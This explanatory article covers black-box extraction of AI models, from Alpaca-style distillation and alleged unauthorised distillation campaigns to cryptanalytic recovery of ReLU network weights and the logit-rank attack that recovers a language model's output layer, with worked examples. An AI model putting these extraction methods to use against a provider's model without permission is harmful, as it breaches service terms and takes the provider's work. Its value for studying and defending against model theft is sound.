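# Black-box model extraction and the spread of AI capabilities after public release

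## What query access, model copying and public release are

Black-box model extraction means using an AI model's answers to rebuild all or part of the model without access to its internals. The model's parameters (also called weights) are the numbers, set during training, that determine what it does, and they stay on the provider's computers. The copier has only query access, which means they can send inputs and read the outputs, usually through an API, the interface that software uses to send requests to the provider's model. The copy is stored on the copier's own machine, so they can publish it, and people who could never have built the original can then download something like it.

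In March 2023 a Stanford group cheaply trained a language model on a closed model's answers. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started from LLaMA 7B, a language model that Meta had released under a non-commercial licence. They gave text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's closed models, 175 human-written examples and had it write more instructions and answer them, which produced 52,000 pairs for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on the pairs (training an existing model further on new examples) took three hours on eight data-centre chips and cost under $100. Five of the authors compared the two models' answers blind and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times. The group released the weights later. GitLink's *stanford alpaca*, a mirror of the project's code page, lists them as a "weight diff", the difference between Alpaca's parameters and LLaMA's, from which anyone who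 has LLaMA can rebuild Alpaca.

The $600 excludes what Meta spent on LLaMA, the source of most of Alpaca's ability. The preferences of five authors are also a weak measure. They reported that Alpaca made things up more often than the model it imitated.

### What a query gives away

Stanford's queries returned plain text. For classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, list five kinds of reply, from least to most revealing. The barest is the label alone ("cat"). Then come the label with the model's confidence in it, the few likeliest labels with their scores, the scores for every label, and finally the logits, the raw numbers a model computes before turning them into probabilities. The conversion is a function called softmax,

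p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where z_i is the logit for label i. Add the same constant to every logit and the probabilities stay exactly as they were, so logits show something that probabilities hide. A bare label hides far more. It reads "cat" whether the model was 99% sure or 40% sure with "lynx" close behind.

More detailed outputs should help the copier, but how much they help has to be measured. Jagielski and colleagues copied a 1,000-category image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. A copy that learned from only the classifier's five highest probabilities did about as well as one that learned from all 1,000. In one pair of runs, the true label was among the copy's top five guesses 85.0% of the time with five probabilities and 84.8% of the time with all 1,000.

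A chatbot's text is roughly a long string of labels. Each word or word-piece is one pick from the model's vocabulary, and the reader doesn't see the alternatives. The text can also include a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model produces before its final answer. Many providers now hide it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, reports that traces can contain information that the final answer leaves out. To test their value, OpenAI trained two versions of one model, one on a stronger model's exact traces and the other on what an ordinary user sees: final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and tool use. A Spanish news report, OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, gives the results. After a first round of training, the exact traces usually produced the better model. After further training,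 they did so only at the highest level of computing power tested, and below that level the version trained without them was better. So the traces have some value, but the visible text already seems to contain much of what a copier wants. This was an internal OpenAI study, and the company has a commercial interest in guarding its traces.

### Four things an attacker may want

People say "stealing a model" for several different aims, and success at one says little about the others.

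The most literal aim of model extraction is to recover the model's parameters, which Jagielski and colleagues call exact extraction. They explain why a copier can never do this for many neural networks using only the model's answers. In a common type of network, doubling the weights and bias feeding into a unit and halving the weights leading out of it changes the parameters but not the network's behaviour, so no query could detect the difference. The most a copier can hope for is what they call functionally equivalent extraction, which produces a copy Ô that matches the original O on every possible input: Ô(x) = O(x) for all x.

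Fidelity asks for less. It is how often the copy gives the same output as the original, mistakes included, on inputs x from some chosen distribution:

fidelity = Pr[Ô(x) = O(x)].

Task accuracy leaves the original out of the comparison and counts how often the copy gives the correct output y:

task accuracy = Pr[Ô(x) = y].

*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) defines fidelity as agreement with the target model's answers and task accuracy as agreement with the true labels in the dataset.

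Suppose a spam filter sorts 100 messages and gets 70 right. Someone trains a copy on the filter's outputs, but starts from a better language model. The copy gets 68 of those 70 right and 28 of the other 30, so its task accuracy is 96%. The two filters agree only on the 68 messages both got right and the 2 both got wrong, so the copy's fidelity is 70%.

A gap that wide needs a target that is often wrong. If the original is right on a fraction a of the inputs and the copy on a fraction b, both are right (and therefore agree) on at least a + b − 1 of them. Two classifiers that each score 95% must agree at least 90% of the time. In Jagielski and colleagues' own tests the two measures sit close together for this reason: on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the original was 95.75% accurate, and a copy that used 4,000 queries was right 93.3% of the time and agreed with the original 94.0%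 of the time. The bound assumes one correct answer per input, however. Two good essays or two working programs can differ in nearly every word. With language models the natural thing to measure is task accuracy, and a claim that somebody has "cloned" a chatbot usually comes down to that. (The blind comparison of Alpaca measured neither quantity. It recorded which answer the judges liked better.)

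The remaining aim is to find inputs that make the target err. Jagielski and colleagues call this reconnaissance, as opposed to theft. The attacker builds a substitute model, studies its internals, finds an input that fools it and then tries that input on the real target. The accurate spam filter would be a poor choice for this purpose, because it catches most of the messages that the original lets through. A spammer would do much better with a copy that is right only 70% of the time but repeats all 30 of the original's mistakes.

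### Distillation

Most copying of language models works by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). For each question, training adjusts the student's parameters to make it slightly more likely to produce the teacher's answer. A developer who owns both models can also use the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, but an outsider usually has only the text.

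Copying a model's abilities can take very little text. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) had one of Google's Gemini models answer 59,000 questions and show its reasoning, then kept 1,000 of the results, chosen for difficulty, variety and clean formatting. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on those 1,000 took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, Qwen's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when it was forced to reason for longer. The Gemini model scored 60.0%. The exam has only 30 questions, so the gap between 56.7% and 60.0% is a single question, too small to be reliable. On a separate set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen's score also rose, from 84.0% to 92.6%.

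An automated grader judged only 53.6% of the copied solutions correct. The student seems to have learned a way of working, or perhaps a readiness to use what Qwen could already do, more than it learned correct answers. It's hard to tell which from the scores alone.

The s1 group targeted one skill. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* that copying a teacher's general ability to follow instructions typically takes many more queries, because the questions have to cover many subjects. They regard copying a single skill as the more pressing threat to companies that sell access.

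AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling Anthropic's model Claude without permission. A US government advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), also acknowledges that the technique is legitimate and useful.

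A use is unauthorised when the provider refuses permission for it, so whether training on the same answers breaches a contract can depend on who the buyer is. OpenAI's customer agreement forbids using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. A similar term covered text-davinci-003 in 2023, and the Stanford group gave it as one of the reasons for restricting Alpaca to academic research. Anthropic's complaint is partly about access, since it does not sell Claude commercially in China and alleges that the laboratories gained access through fraudulent accounts.

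Anthropic calls forbidden distillation a "distillation attack". OpenAI prefers "adversarial distillation", which its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines as systematically using a model's answers or reasoning, without permission, to build or improve a different model. "Unauthorised distillation" is a plainer term for the same conduct. IBTimes UK notes that the recent allegations mostly concern possible breaches of service agreements, not conduct that a court has established.

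### Forms of release

A model's developer decides how much access to give other people. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels, from fully closed to fully open.

| Level | What outsiders get | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | There is nothing to withdraw |
| Gradual or staged | Access in steps, as with OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out in four sizes over nine months in 2019 | Later steps, yes; weights already downloaded, no |
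| Hosted | A website or app to type into | Yes |
| Cloud or API | Queries by software, sometimes fine-tuning | Yes |
| Downloadable | The weights | No |
| Fully open | The weights, training data, code and documentation | No |

Anyone may download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so it belongs in the last two rows. Developers can also restrict who can download a model, but Solaiman considers that unreliable because a recipient can pass the files on. In 2022, Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

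The Stanford group let people query Alpaca through a public demo, with a content filter and a watermark on its outputs, and also published the training recipe and the 52,000 answers. It later took the demo down, citing hosting costs and the filter's inadequacies, but it could not withdraw the recipe and answers in the same way. The group had said from the start that people could get round the filter and the watermark once they had the weights or had trained a model of their own.

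Copying complicates this scheme because it can move a capability from the API row to the downloadable row even though the original developer never chose to release it. A provider can close a customer's account within seconds, but the customer keeps any answers they have already saved.

### From a query to somebody else's computer

Copying gives a capability to people who could not have built it only if queries yield a copy, the copy has some useful capability, somebody releases or shares it, and people with few resources can run it.

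The Hugging Face page for *Qwen3.5-27B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled* describes a hobbyist's self-funded project from 2026, which fine-tuned an open-weight Qwen model on reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the traces came from a collection someone else had already posted, so the hobbyist didn't need to query Claude for them. The weights are free to download from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. One user reports running a compressed version in about 16.5 gigabytes of memory on a single RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card. People in this community often compress models this way. *Darwin Family* (2026), whose models include some fine-tuned on Claude Opus 4.6 traces, lists several compressed versions that other people have made and posted.

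It is doubtful that the copying transferred capability. The page advertises an experience "close to Opus", but the tests it describes come from two users and compare the model with other versions of Qwen, not with Claude. Much of what it advertises is a tidier style of reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B was already free to download, so copying can have added at most the difference between Qwen3.5-27B and this model.

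Each of the other steps can fail on its own. A provider may cut off an account before the copier has enough answers, or return too little information in each answer. A company that distils a rival's model may keep the weights private and sell access, so the company benefits but the public has nothing to download. A released model may also be too big to run on personal hardware. Solaiman warned in 2023 that ordinary personal hardware was unlikely to support large and powerful models, and running a 27-billion-parameter model on a gaming card doesn't show what the largest models need. Anthropic also claims that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards (the training, filters and account rules that prevent harmful use). That claim concerns how dangerous a copy would be, and it needs separate evidence.

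### Kinds of evidence

Proofs can establish what queries can recover, but only under assumptions about the network and the API's output that commercial APIs often don't meet. Laboratory experiments are the best source on cause and effect, because researchers can train the same starting model with and without the copied answers. However, these experiments mostly use smaller models, and nobody tries to stop the copying. Experiments on defences do include attempts to stop it, but they test the defences only against attacks that the researchers thought to try.

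Providers' own reports are nearly indispensable for studying extraction outside the laboratory, because only providers hold the account records. But providers have a stake in the matter, and the companies they accuse dispute their claims. Outsiders can partly work around the lack of records by comparing a rival model's outputs with those of the model it allegedly learned from, but similar outputs alone do not prove that one company trained on another's answers. Public test scores over time show how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. This delay, called the open-weight lag, is the most direct measure of spread, but it does not separate copying from the other reasons open-weight models improve.

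## Proofs and tests of recovering a model's parameters from its answers

Recovering a model's parameters from its answers requires solving equations in which the parameters are the unknowns and each query supplies an input and an output. For the simplest models this is school algebra, and researchers have copied models on commercial services this way for a few cents. It gets much harder as models grow, and the published attacks on language models recover one layer.

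### Solving for a simple model

Logistic regression is a common way to sort inputs into two classes, such as spam and not spam. The model multiplies each of its d input features by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and squeezes the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))).

Anyone who sees p can undo the squeezing, as Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out. The logarithm of the odds is

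ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b,

and the right-hand side is a plain linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. There are d weights and one bias, so d + 1 queries settle everything, as long as no query repeats what the others already tell the copier.

Suppose a model with two features returns 0.269 for the input (0, 0), 0.731 for (1, 0) and 0.119 for (0, 1). The log-odds are −1, 1 and −2. The first input is all zeros, so b = −1. The second gives w₁ + b = 1, so w₁ = 2, and the third gives w₂ + b = −2, so w₂ = −1. The copier now has the whole model and can calculate that it would return 0.953 for (3, 2) without querying it.

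The number of queries depends on how many features the model has, not on the amount of training data. Copying a 40-feature model takes 41 queries, even if it was trained on a million labelled records. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests on public datasets, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than a billionth.

They then tried two companies that trained models for customers and answered queries about them. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction. Copying a model that read handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents. Copying a model that predicted income from census records took 1,485 queries and cost fifteen cents. The income model was harder to copy because Amazon sorted each numeric input into a bin before passing it to the model. They first had to find the edges of the bins by varying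 each number across its range and noting where the output jumped. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

The other company, BigML, let customers charge for access to decision trees, which sort an input through a chain of questions about its features. A tree has no formula to invert, but BigML returned a confidence score with each answer. The score usually differed from one endpoint of the tree to the next, so it could identify the path that the input had taken. By changing one feature at a time and checking whether the score changed, the copier could work out each question. Copying a credit-risk tree with 26 endpoints took 1,150 queries and about ten and a half minutes.

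The team attacked only models in its own accounts. The results therefore show that the two services returned enough information to copy a model exactly, but not whether anyone had copied a paying customer's model.

Neural networks were already harder to recover. One test model, with a layer of 20 units between input and output, had 2,225 unknowns, and the equations were no longer linear. The team had to fit a second network to the answers by gradual adjustment, which can settle on a wrong solution. With 11,125 queries, five per unknown, the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs, though a close match between outputs doesn't prove that the parameters match too.

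These attacks all used the model's probabilities. When the team used only the label, they could still copy linear models with a method that Lowd and Meek published in 2005, which searches for inputs on the boundary between the two classes. This took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with the probabilities, but still a small number.

### Finding the corners of a network

Fitting a new network to a model's answers gives an approximate copy. To recover the actual parameters of larger networks, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) uses a peculiarity of the rectified linear unit (ReLU). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and its bias to get a total z, then outputs z if it is positive and zero otherwise.

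A network of ReLUs computes a straight-line function of its input as long as no unit switches on or off. When a unit switches, the slope of the output changes abruptly. Carlini and colleagues call the inputs where this happens critical points, which can be pictured as corners in the function's graph.

Here is a tiny network with one unit and two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1) + 5.

The copier knows the form of this function but none of the numbers. They hold x₂ at 0 and increase x₁. The output stays at 5 until x₁ reaches 0.5, then rises by 6 per unit, so there is a corner at (0.5, 0). In practice they would find the corner by binary search, comparing the slopes at the two ends of a line segment. If the slopes differ, they cut the segment in half and look again.

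Next the copier measures how the slope changes at the corner in each direction. It jumps from 0 to 6 along x₁, which is 3 × 2, and from 0 to −3 along x₂, which is 3 × (−1). The 3 is the weight leading out of the unit. Dividing one jump by the other cancels it and leaves the ratio of the incoming weights, 2 to −1. The unit's total must be zero at the corner, so 2 × 0.5 − 0 + b = 0, which gives a bias of b = −1.

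The ratio is all the copier needs, because the doubling and halving of weights that Jagielski and colleagues described leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

A real network has many units that all affect the slope at once. But if the copier takes small enough steps, only one unit switches. The others contribute the same amount on both sides of the corner, so their effects cancel when the copier subtracts one slope from the other.

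Once the copier knows the first layer, they can compute its outputs themselves, which Carlini and colleagues call "peeling off" the layer. The attack then repeats, treating the second layer as the first, but with two complications.

The copier can't tell which layer a corner belongs to, so it treats every corner as though it came from the current layer. Corners from the same unit in that layer repeatedly give the same weights, while corners from deeper layers give inconsistent answers, and the copier discards those.

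The other complication is that the copier can't choose the inputs to the second layer freely, as it could for the first. These inputs are outputs of ReLUs, so they are never negative, and on average about half of them are zero. When an input is zero, the weight attached to it has no effect, so the copier can't measure it. Each corner therefore gives only some of a unit's weights, and the copier has to combine several corners of the same unit to get them all.

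The largest network in the 2020 tests classified handwritten digits. It had 100,480 parameters in a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of 128 units. Extraction took less than an hour and about 3 million queries, or roughly 30 per parameter. On the worst possible input, the copy's output differed from the original's by about 0.00000003. The deepest network had three hidden layers but only 1,110 parameters, and extracting it took about 230,000 queries.

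### Working out which side is on

The reason the deep networks were so small is that a corner looks the same from both sides. Compare a unit that computes max(0, z) with one that computes max(0, −z). They switch at the same inputs, and since

max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z,

the difference between them is a straight line, which has no corner. So the copier knows the unit's weights up to a plus or minus sign. In the toy network the sign is obvious, because the output sits still at 5 on one side. In a larger network the slopes of all the other units are piled on top, and neither side looks flat.

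If a layer has no more units than inputs, the copier can often get around this by looking for one input that raises only the target unit's total and another that lowers only that total. The unit is off for whichever of the two leaves the network's output unchanged. If the layer has more units than inputs, such a pair may not exist, and Carlini and colleagues then had to try every combination of signs in the layer. There are about a million combinations for 20 units and about 10⁷⁷ for 256 units, which is too many for any computer to try.

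Three years later, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) showed how to avoid the search without isolating the unit. The copier starts at a corner and makes a small change to the input, called a "wiggle", chosen to affect the target unit a lot and the others only a little. It then makes the opposite change from the same corner. One change turns the unit on, so its effect reaches the output, and the other turns it off, so the ReLU blocks the effect. The output should usually change more when the unit is on. A single comparison can mislead because the other units also react a little, so the copier repeats it at 200 corners and looks at the overall pattern. With this method, the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of doubling with every extra unit.

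They tested this on an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and 1.25 million parameters. Finding one sign took about four minutes. They estimate that a computer with 256 cores, working on a whole layer at once, would finish all eight layers in about 32 minutes. In the first two layers and the last, they used quicker algebraic methods, which got every sign right. In the five layers between, the wiggle method got 3 of 1,280 signs wrong, all among the low-confidence cases that it sets aside to recheck.

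The half-hour experiment on the 1.25-million-parameter network covered only the signs, though the paper's abstract makes it easy to think the whole network was extracted in that time. Canales-Martínez and colleagues rely on the 2020 method for the rest of each weight. The target was also a poor classifier for its time. It got 52.5% of its test images right, when the best models scored 99.5%, because it was built from plain layers of ReLUs, a design people don't use for good image classifiers.

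### Attacks with less to go on

Carlini and colleagues assumed in their 2020 attack that the copier knows the network's architecture (the number of layers and the number of units in each), can submit any numbers as input, and sees the raw output calculated to 64-bit precision, about 16 significant digits. They thought that most of these assumptions could be relaxed, and later work has partly confirmed this.

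*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes the first attack that produces an equivalent copy of a ReLU network from labels alone. It worked on networks with up to 100,000 parameters, within several hours on a single processor core. The attack follows the boundary where the label changes, for example from "cat" to "dog". This boundary is made of flat pieces, each of which reveals some information about the weights. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of queries in this attack grows manageably with the size of the network, but the computing time grows exponentially. It credits a later attack by Carlini and others with solving the problem of exponential computing time by studying how the boundary bends near the point where a unit switches on or off.

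Keeping the architecture secret doesn't seem to help much either, at least for this kind of network. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, guess the number of units in a layer. They assume one, run part of the attack, then assume two, and so on. Wrong guesses are detectable. For example, if a layer has 20 units and the copier guesses 23, the weights recovered for the next layer end in three zeros, one for each unit that doesn't exist.

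They recovered the right architecture in every network they tested. The largest had two hidden layers of 64 units, about 55,000 parameters in all, and the faster of their two methods took 8.4 million queries and 44 minutes. (In some runs on smaller networks they gave the slower method the correct signs, so those runs weren't complete attacks. The run on the largest network was.)

Limited numerical precision is harder to overcome. To measure a slope, the copier compares outputs at two very close inputs, and rounding error can be larger than the difference between them. In the 2020 work, an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could be enough to prevent recovery of the third. Carlini and colleagues addressed this with a refinement step that doubles the number of correct digits. Their method still assumed 64-bit arithmetic, and many deployed models use lower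 precision.

Abad and colleagues tried 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, using all of a network's outputs at once. Suppose the toy network had a second output that multiplied the same unit by −1 instead of 3. At the corner, the slopes of the first output jump by (6, −3) and those of the second by (−2, 1). Both are multiples of (2, −1), so the copier gets two measurements of the same direction from one query and can combine them to reduce the error. This improved the recovered weights, most clearly at 32 bits. Some of their further refinements can make the results worse at lower precision, because the copier can no longer tell reliably whether a small step has crossed a corner. If the unit is in the last hidden layer, comparing the two outputs also reveals the ratio of its outgoing weights, here 3 to −1, but Abad and colleagues say this doesn't directly strengthen a complete attack.

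| Attack | What the copier has | Largest network reported | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Raw output, known architecture | 100,480 parameters, one hidden layer | About 3 million queries, under an hour |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | Raw output, known architecture | 1.25 million parameters, eight hidden layers (signs only) | About 32 minutes on 256 cores (estimate) |
| *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* | Labels, known architecture | Up to 100,000 parameters | Several hours on one core |
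| Shen and colleagues | Raw output, unknown architecture | About 55,000 parameters, two hidden layers | About 8.4 million queries, 44 minutes |

### What the hardness results rule out

Some theorems show that learning a neural network from examples is extremely difficult, and they seem at first to contradict the results above. In the best known, from 1993, Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any network with just three units could have produced a given list of inputs and outputs. This means that nobody knows an efficient method that works for every list, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

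But this barrier assumes that somebody else chose the inputs. As Canales-Martínez and colleagues point out, a copier with query access chooses its own, so the barrier probably doesn't apply. In a binary search for a corner, for example, each query depends on the answer to the last one. A fixed list of other people's queries would almost never contain two inputs very close together on either side of the same corner.

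Carlini and colleagues mention another such result, about networks with random weights. Learning these networks becomes exponentially harder as they get deeper in the statistical query model, where the learner sees only averages over many examples. That theorem doesn't cover the corner attack either, because the attack depends on exact answers to individual questions.

Fefferman, however, proved in 1994 that knowing a network's output for every possible input is enough to determine its architecture and weights, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the units. His theorem covers networks built from sigmoids, which are smooth S-shaped functions with no corners. But the proof doesn't give a copier a practical way to get the weights from a limited number of queries.

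A proof that copying a given model must take a huge number of queries would need a lower bound for extraction as a whole, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Caliber* "remains open". They prove something much narrower. If a provider adds fresh random noise to a model's scores, a copier must repeat a query some minimum number of times to recover the clean scores for that one input. Designers of encryption build their ciphers to withstand an opponent who chooses the inputs, but as Carlini and colleagues note, nobody designs neural networks with that in mind.

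So the theorems give providers little reassurance. Large commercial models are protected because they break the attacks' assumptions. The 2020 and 2023 attacks need units with sharp corners, and many language models use smooth ones. This limit may be weakening, as Shen and colleagues cite a 2026 conference paper by Asselineau and others on extracting networks with non-linear activations more generally. The 2023 attack also assumes that no connection skips a layer, but transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots, have many that do. Canales-Martínez and colleagues leave transformers and text as open problems. Text is difficult because a copier can change a pixel's brightness by a millionth and see what happens to the output, but can't change a word by such a small amount.

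### The output layer of a language model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which Carlini also worked on, attacks a language model's last layer first. The attack needs only the logits for many different prompts and doesn't use small changes to the input.

Before it picks the next word, a language model boils the prompt down to a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. The number h is the model's width. The output layer is a table W with one row of h weights for each of the l words in the vocabulary. To get a word's logit, the model multiplies its row by the hidden state, entry by entry, and adds up the results. For all the words at once,

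z = W·g(p),

where g(p) is the hidden state for prompt p. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width, and the attack depends on this.

Suppose the copier sends n prompts and writes the logits side by side, one column per prompt. The result is a table Q with l rows and n columns, and

Q = W·G,

where the columns of G are the hidden states. Every column of Q is therefore a mixture of the same h columns of W. The rank of a table is the largest number of columns you can pick from it such that none of those picked is a mixture of the rest of the pick. The rank of Q can therefore never exceed h, however many prompts the copier sends. It reaches h once the prompts are varied enough, provided that no column of W is itself a mixture of the others.

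Here is a model with a vocabulary of five words and a width of two. The copier sees only the last three columns.

| Word | Row of W | Prompt 1, state (1, 2) | Prompt 2, state (3, 1) | Prompt 3, state (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| runs | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| sleeps | (−1, 3) | 5 | 0 | −5 |

The model returns five numbers for each prompt, and the third column equals the second minus the first. Any further prompt would also produce a combination of the first two columns, so the rank is two, which is also the model's width.

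With thousands of words nobody can spot this by eye, so the copier uses singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that rewrites the table as

Q = U·Σ·Vᵀ.

The columns of U are perpendicular directions, and the entries of Σ, the singular values, measure how strongly the data vary along each one. The toy table's singular values are 9.39, 7.61 and 0. Two are above zero, so the width is two. In a real model, rounding turns the zeros into very small numbers, so the copier looks for a sudden drop in the values.

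The same calculation nearly recovers the output layer, W. The columns of U with large singular values span the same space as the columns of W, so each is a linear combination of W's columns. The copier therefore gets W·M, where M is an unknown invertible h × h matrix.

In all three columns of the toy model, the logit for "fish" is the logit for "cat" plus the logit for "dog". The logit for "runs" is twice "cat" minus "dog", and "sleeps" is three times "dog" minus "cat". These relations hold for every prompt. They are the rows of W, written with "cat" and "dog" as the units. But the model might use other units, because doubling the first column of W and halving the first number in every hidden state leaves every logit the same.

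The argument also holds if the provider returns log-probabilities instead of logits. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same constant from every entry in a column. If the copier subtracts the "cat" row from every other row, these constants cancel, and in the toy model the remaining table still has rank two.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* reports tests on a range of open-source models, where anyone can check the recovered weights against the real ones. The attack recovered both the width and the output layer. After allowing for the unknown M, the typical error in a weight was 100 to 500 times smaller than that of a random guess. The paper also proves that a copier can't eliminate M completely, and so can't recover W exactly, if the model is a transformer with residual connections, in which each layer adds its result to a running total.

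*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how the copier can still narrow down M. The last step before the output layer rescales the hidden states so that they lie on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, a squashed ball, so the logits lie on its surface. The copier fits an ellipsoid to the logits and works out which stretch would turn it back into a sphere. After that, M can only be a rotation or a reflection. In the toy model, this would reduce the unknown from four numbers to an angle and a possible mirror image. In a wide model, it roughly halves the number of unknowns.

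The 2026 paper then examines the model beneath its output layer. Singular values count the dimensions that the hidden states spread across, which can be more than the number needed to describe them. A coiled spring, for example, takes up three dimensions, but one number is enough to locate a point along the wire. If the model has a narrow non-linear stage below the output layer, the same can be true of its hidden states, and the smaller number shows the stage's width. The copier then knows this detail of the model's design but still doesn't have the stage's weights.

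All of this needs scores, and whether a copier can get them depends on the provider. Wang and colleagues describe production language models as returning log-probabilities for the few most likely words. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) say in *JUDGESTEALER* that most APIs for language models return only text. A copier who gets only text has no table of logits to decompose and would first have to estimate the scores some other way.

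### How far this is from a frontier model

An output layer is a small part of a large model. In a model with 10 billion parameters, a vocabulary of 50,000 words and a width of 4,000, the output layer has 200 million parameters, or 2% of the total. A competitor might like to know the width, because it gives some idea of how big the model is and what it costs to run. But the output layer can't answer questions by itself, because it only turns hidden states into words, and the hidden states come from the other 98% of the model.

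The corner-finding attacks can recover every layer, but only on far smaller networks, and they wouldn't work on a transformer such as Llama 3 405B, one of Meta's open-weight models. To illustrate the gap in size, a model with that many parameters would take about 12 trillion queries at the 2020 rate of 30 per parameter. Work since 2020 has mostly removed assumptions about the same kind of network. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) still describes the field as the reconstruction of fully connected ReLU networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. Shen and colleagues leave more complex architectures for future work.

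None of these papers recovers a whole frontier model or mentions anyone who has. In a survey of earlier attacks, Sun and colleagues name just one case in which queries revealed a language model's weights, and those were only the weights of the output layer. This is fairly weak evidence that no one has done better, because the survey is short and a company or an intelligence agency that had might well keep quiet. Still, frontier models are so much larger than a 100,000-parameter classifier that it would be surprising if an unpublished attack had recovered a whole one.

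Sun and colleagues trained a model to grade other models' answers the way GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 do. They used those two models' grades as training data and did not recover either model's parameters.

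## Laboratory experiments on copying a model's skills

How well distillation copies a skill depends mostly on how narrow the skill is and how capable the student was beforehand.

### How a student learns from answers

The copier first needs prompts. They can take questions from a public collection, write their own, or have a model generate variations on a few examples. They send the prompts to the teacher, save the answers and discard useless ones, such as duplicates, refusals and garbled text. They also remove any question that appears in the test they plan to use, because otherwise the student's score will partly reflect memorization. After training, they test the student on new questions. To interpret its score, they need to compare it with the teacher's score and the student's score before training.

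Training needs a measure of how far the student is from the teacher. Suppose a sentence could continue with any of three words. The teacher gives them probabilities p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the student gives them q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). A copier who can see the teacher's probabilities can use the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i).

Here it is 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693, or about 0.085 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). It would be zero if the two sets of probabilities matched.

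Developers who distil their own models often soften both sets of probabilities first, by dividing every logit by a number T called the temperature:

p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T), loss = T² · KL(p(T)‖q(T)).

At T = 2, the teacher's probabilities become roughly (0.52, 0.28, 0.20). The less likely words count for more, so the student learns more about which alternatives the teacher scores close to its top word. The factor T² keeps the training adjustments about the same size when T changes.

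An outsider who gets only text has to use cross-entropy on the words the teacher actually wrote. For a prompt x and an answer made up of words y₁, y₂ and so on,

loss = −Σ_t ln q(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}).

If the teacher wrote the first of the three words, the student's loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. If it wrote the third, the loss is 1.609. Averaged over many samples, the loss is 0.887, which is the teacher's own unpredictability (0.802) plus the same 0.085 as before. The student can't change the 0.802, so with enough samples both losses push it towards the same target. A copier who has only text therefore needs more samples, but may still be able to make a close copy. This doesn't work if the teacher always returns its most likely word, because its answers then don't reveal the 0.2 and 0.1 probabilities of the other two words, and a student trained on them will learn to give the first word every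 time.

### Copying narrow skills

In some early experiments, the prompts didn't have to make sense. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, took BERT, a language model that Google had released for anyone to download, and fine-tuned copies of it for four tasks to serve as targets. They then queried the targets with random words or with Wikipedia passages, and trained fresh copies of BERT on the replies. One of the random questions was "How workforce. Stop who new of Jordan et Wood, displayed the?"

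| Task | Target's score | Copy trained on random words | Copy trained on Wikipedia text | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence positive or negative? | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | $62 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | $388 |
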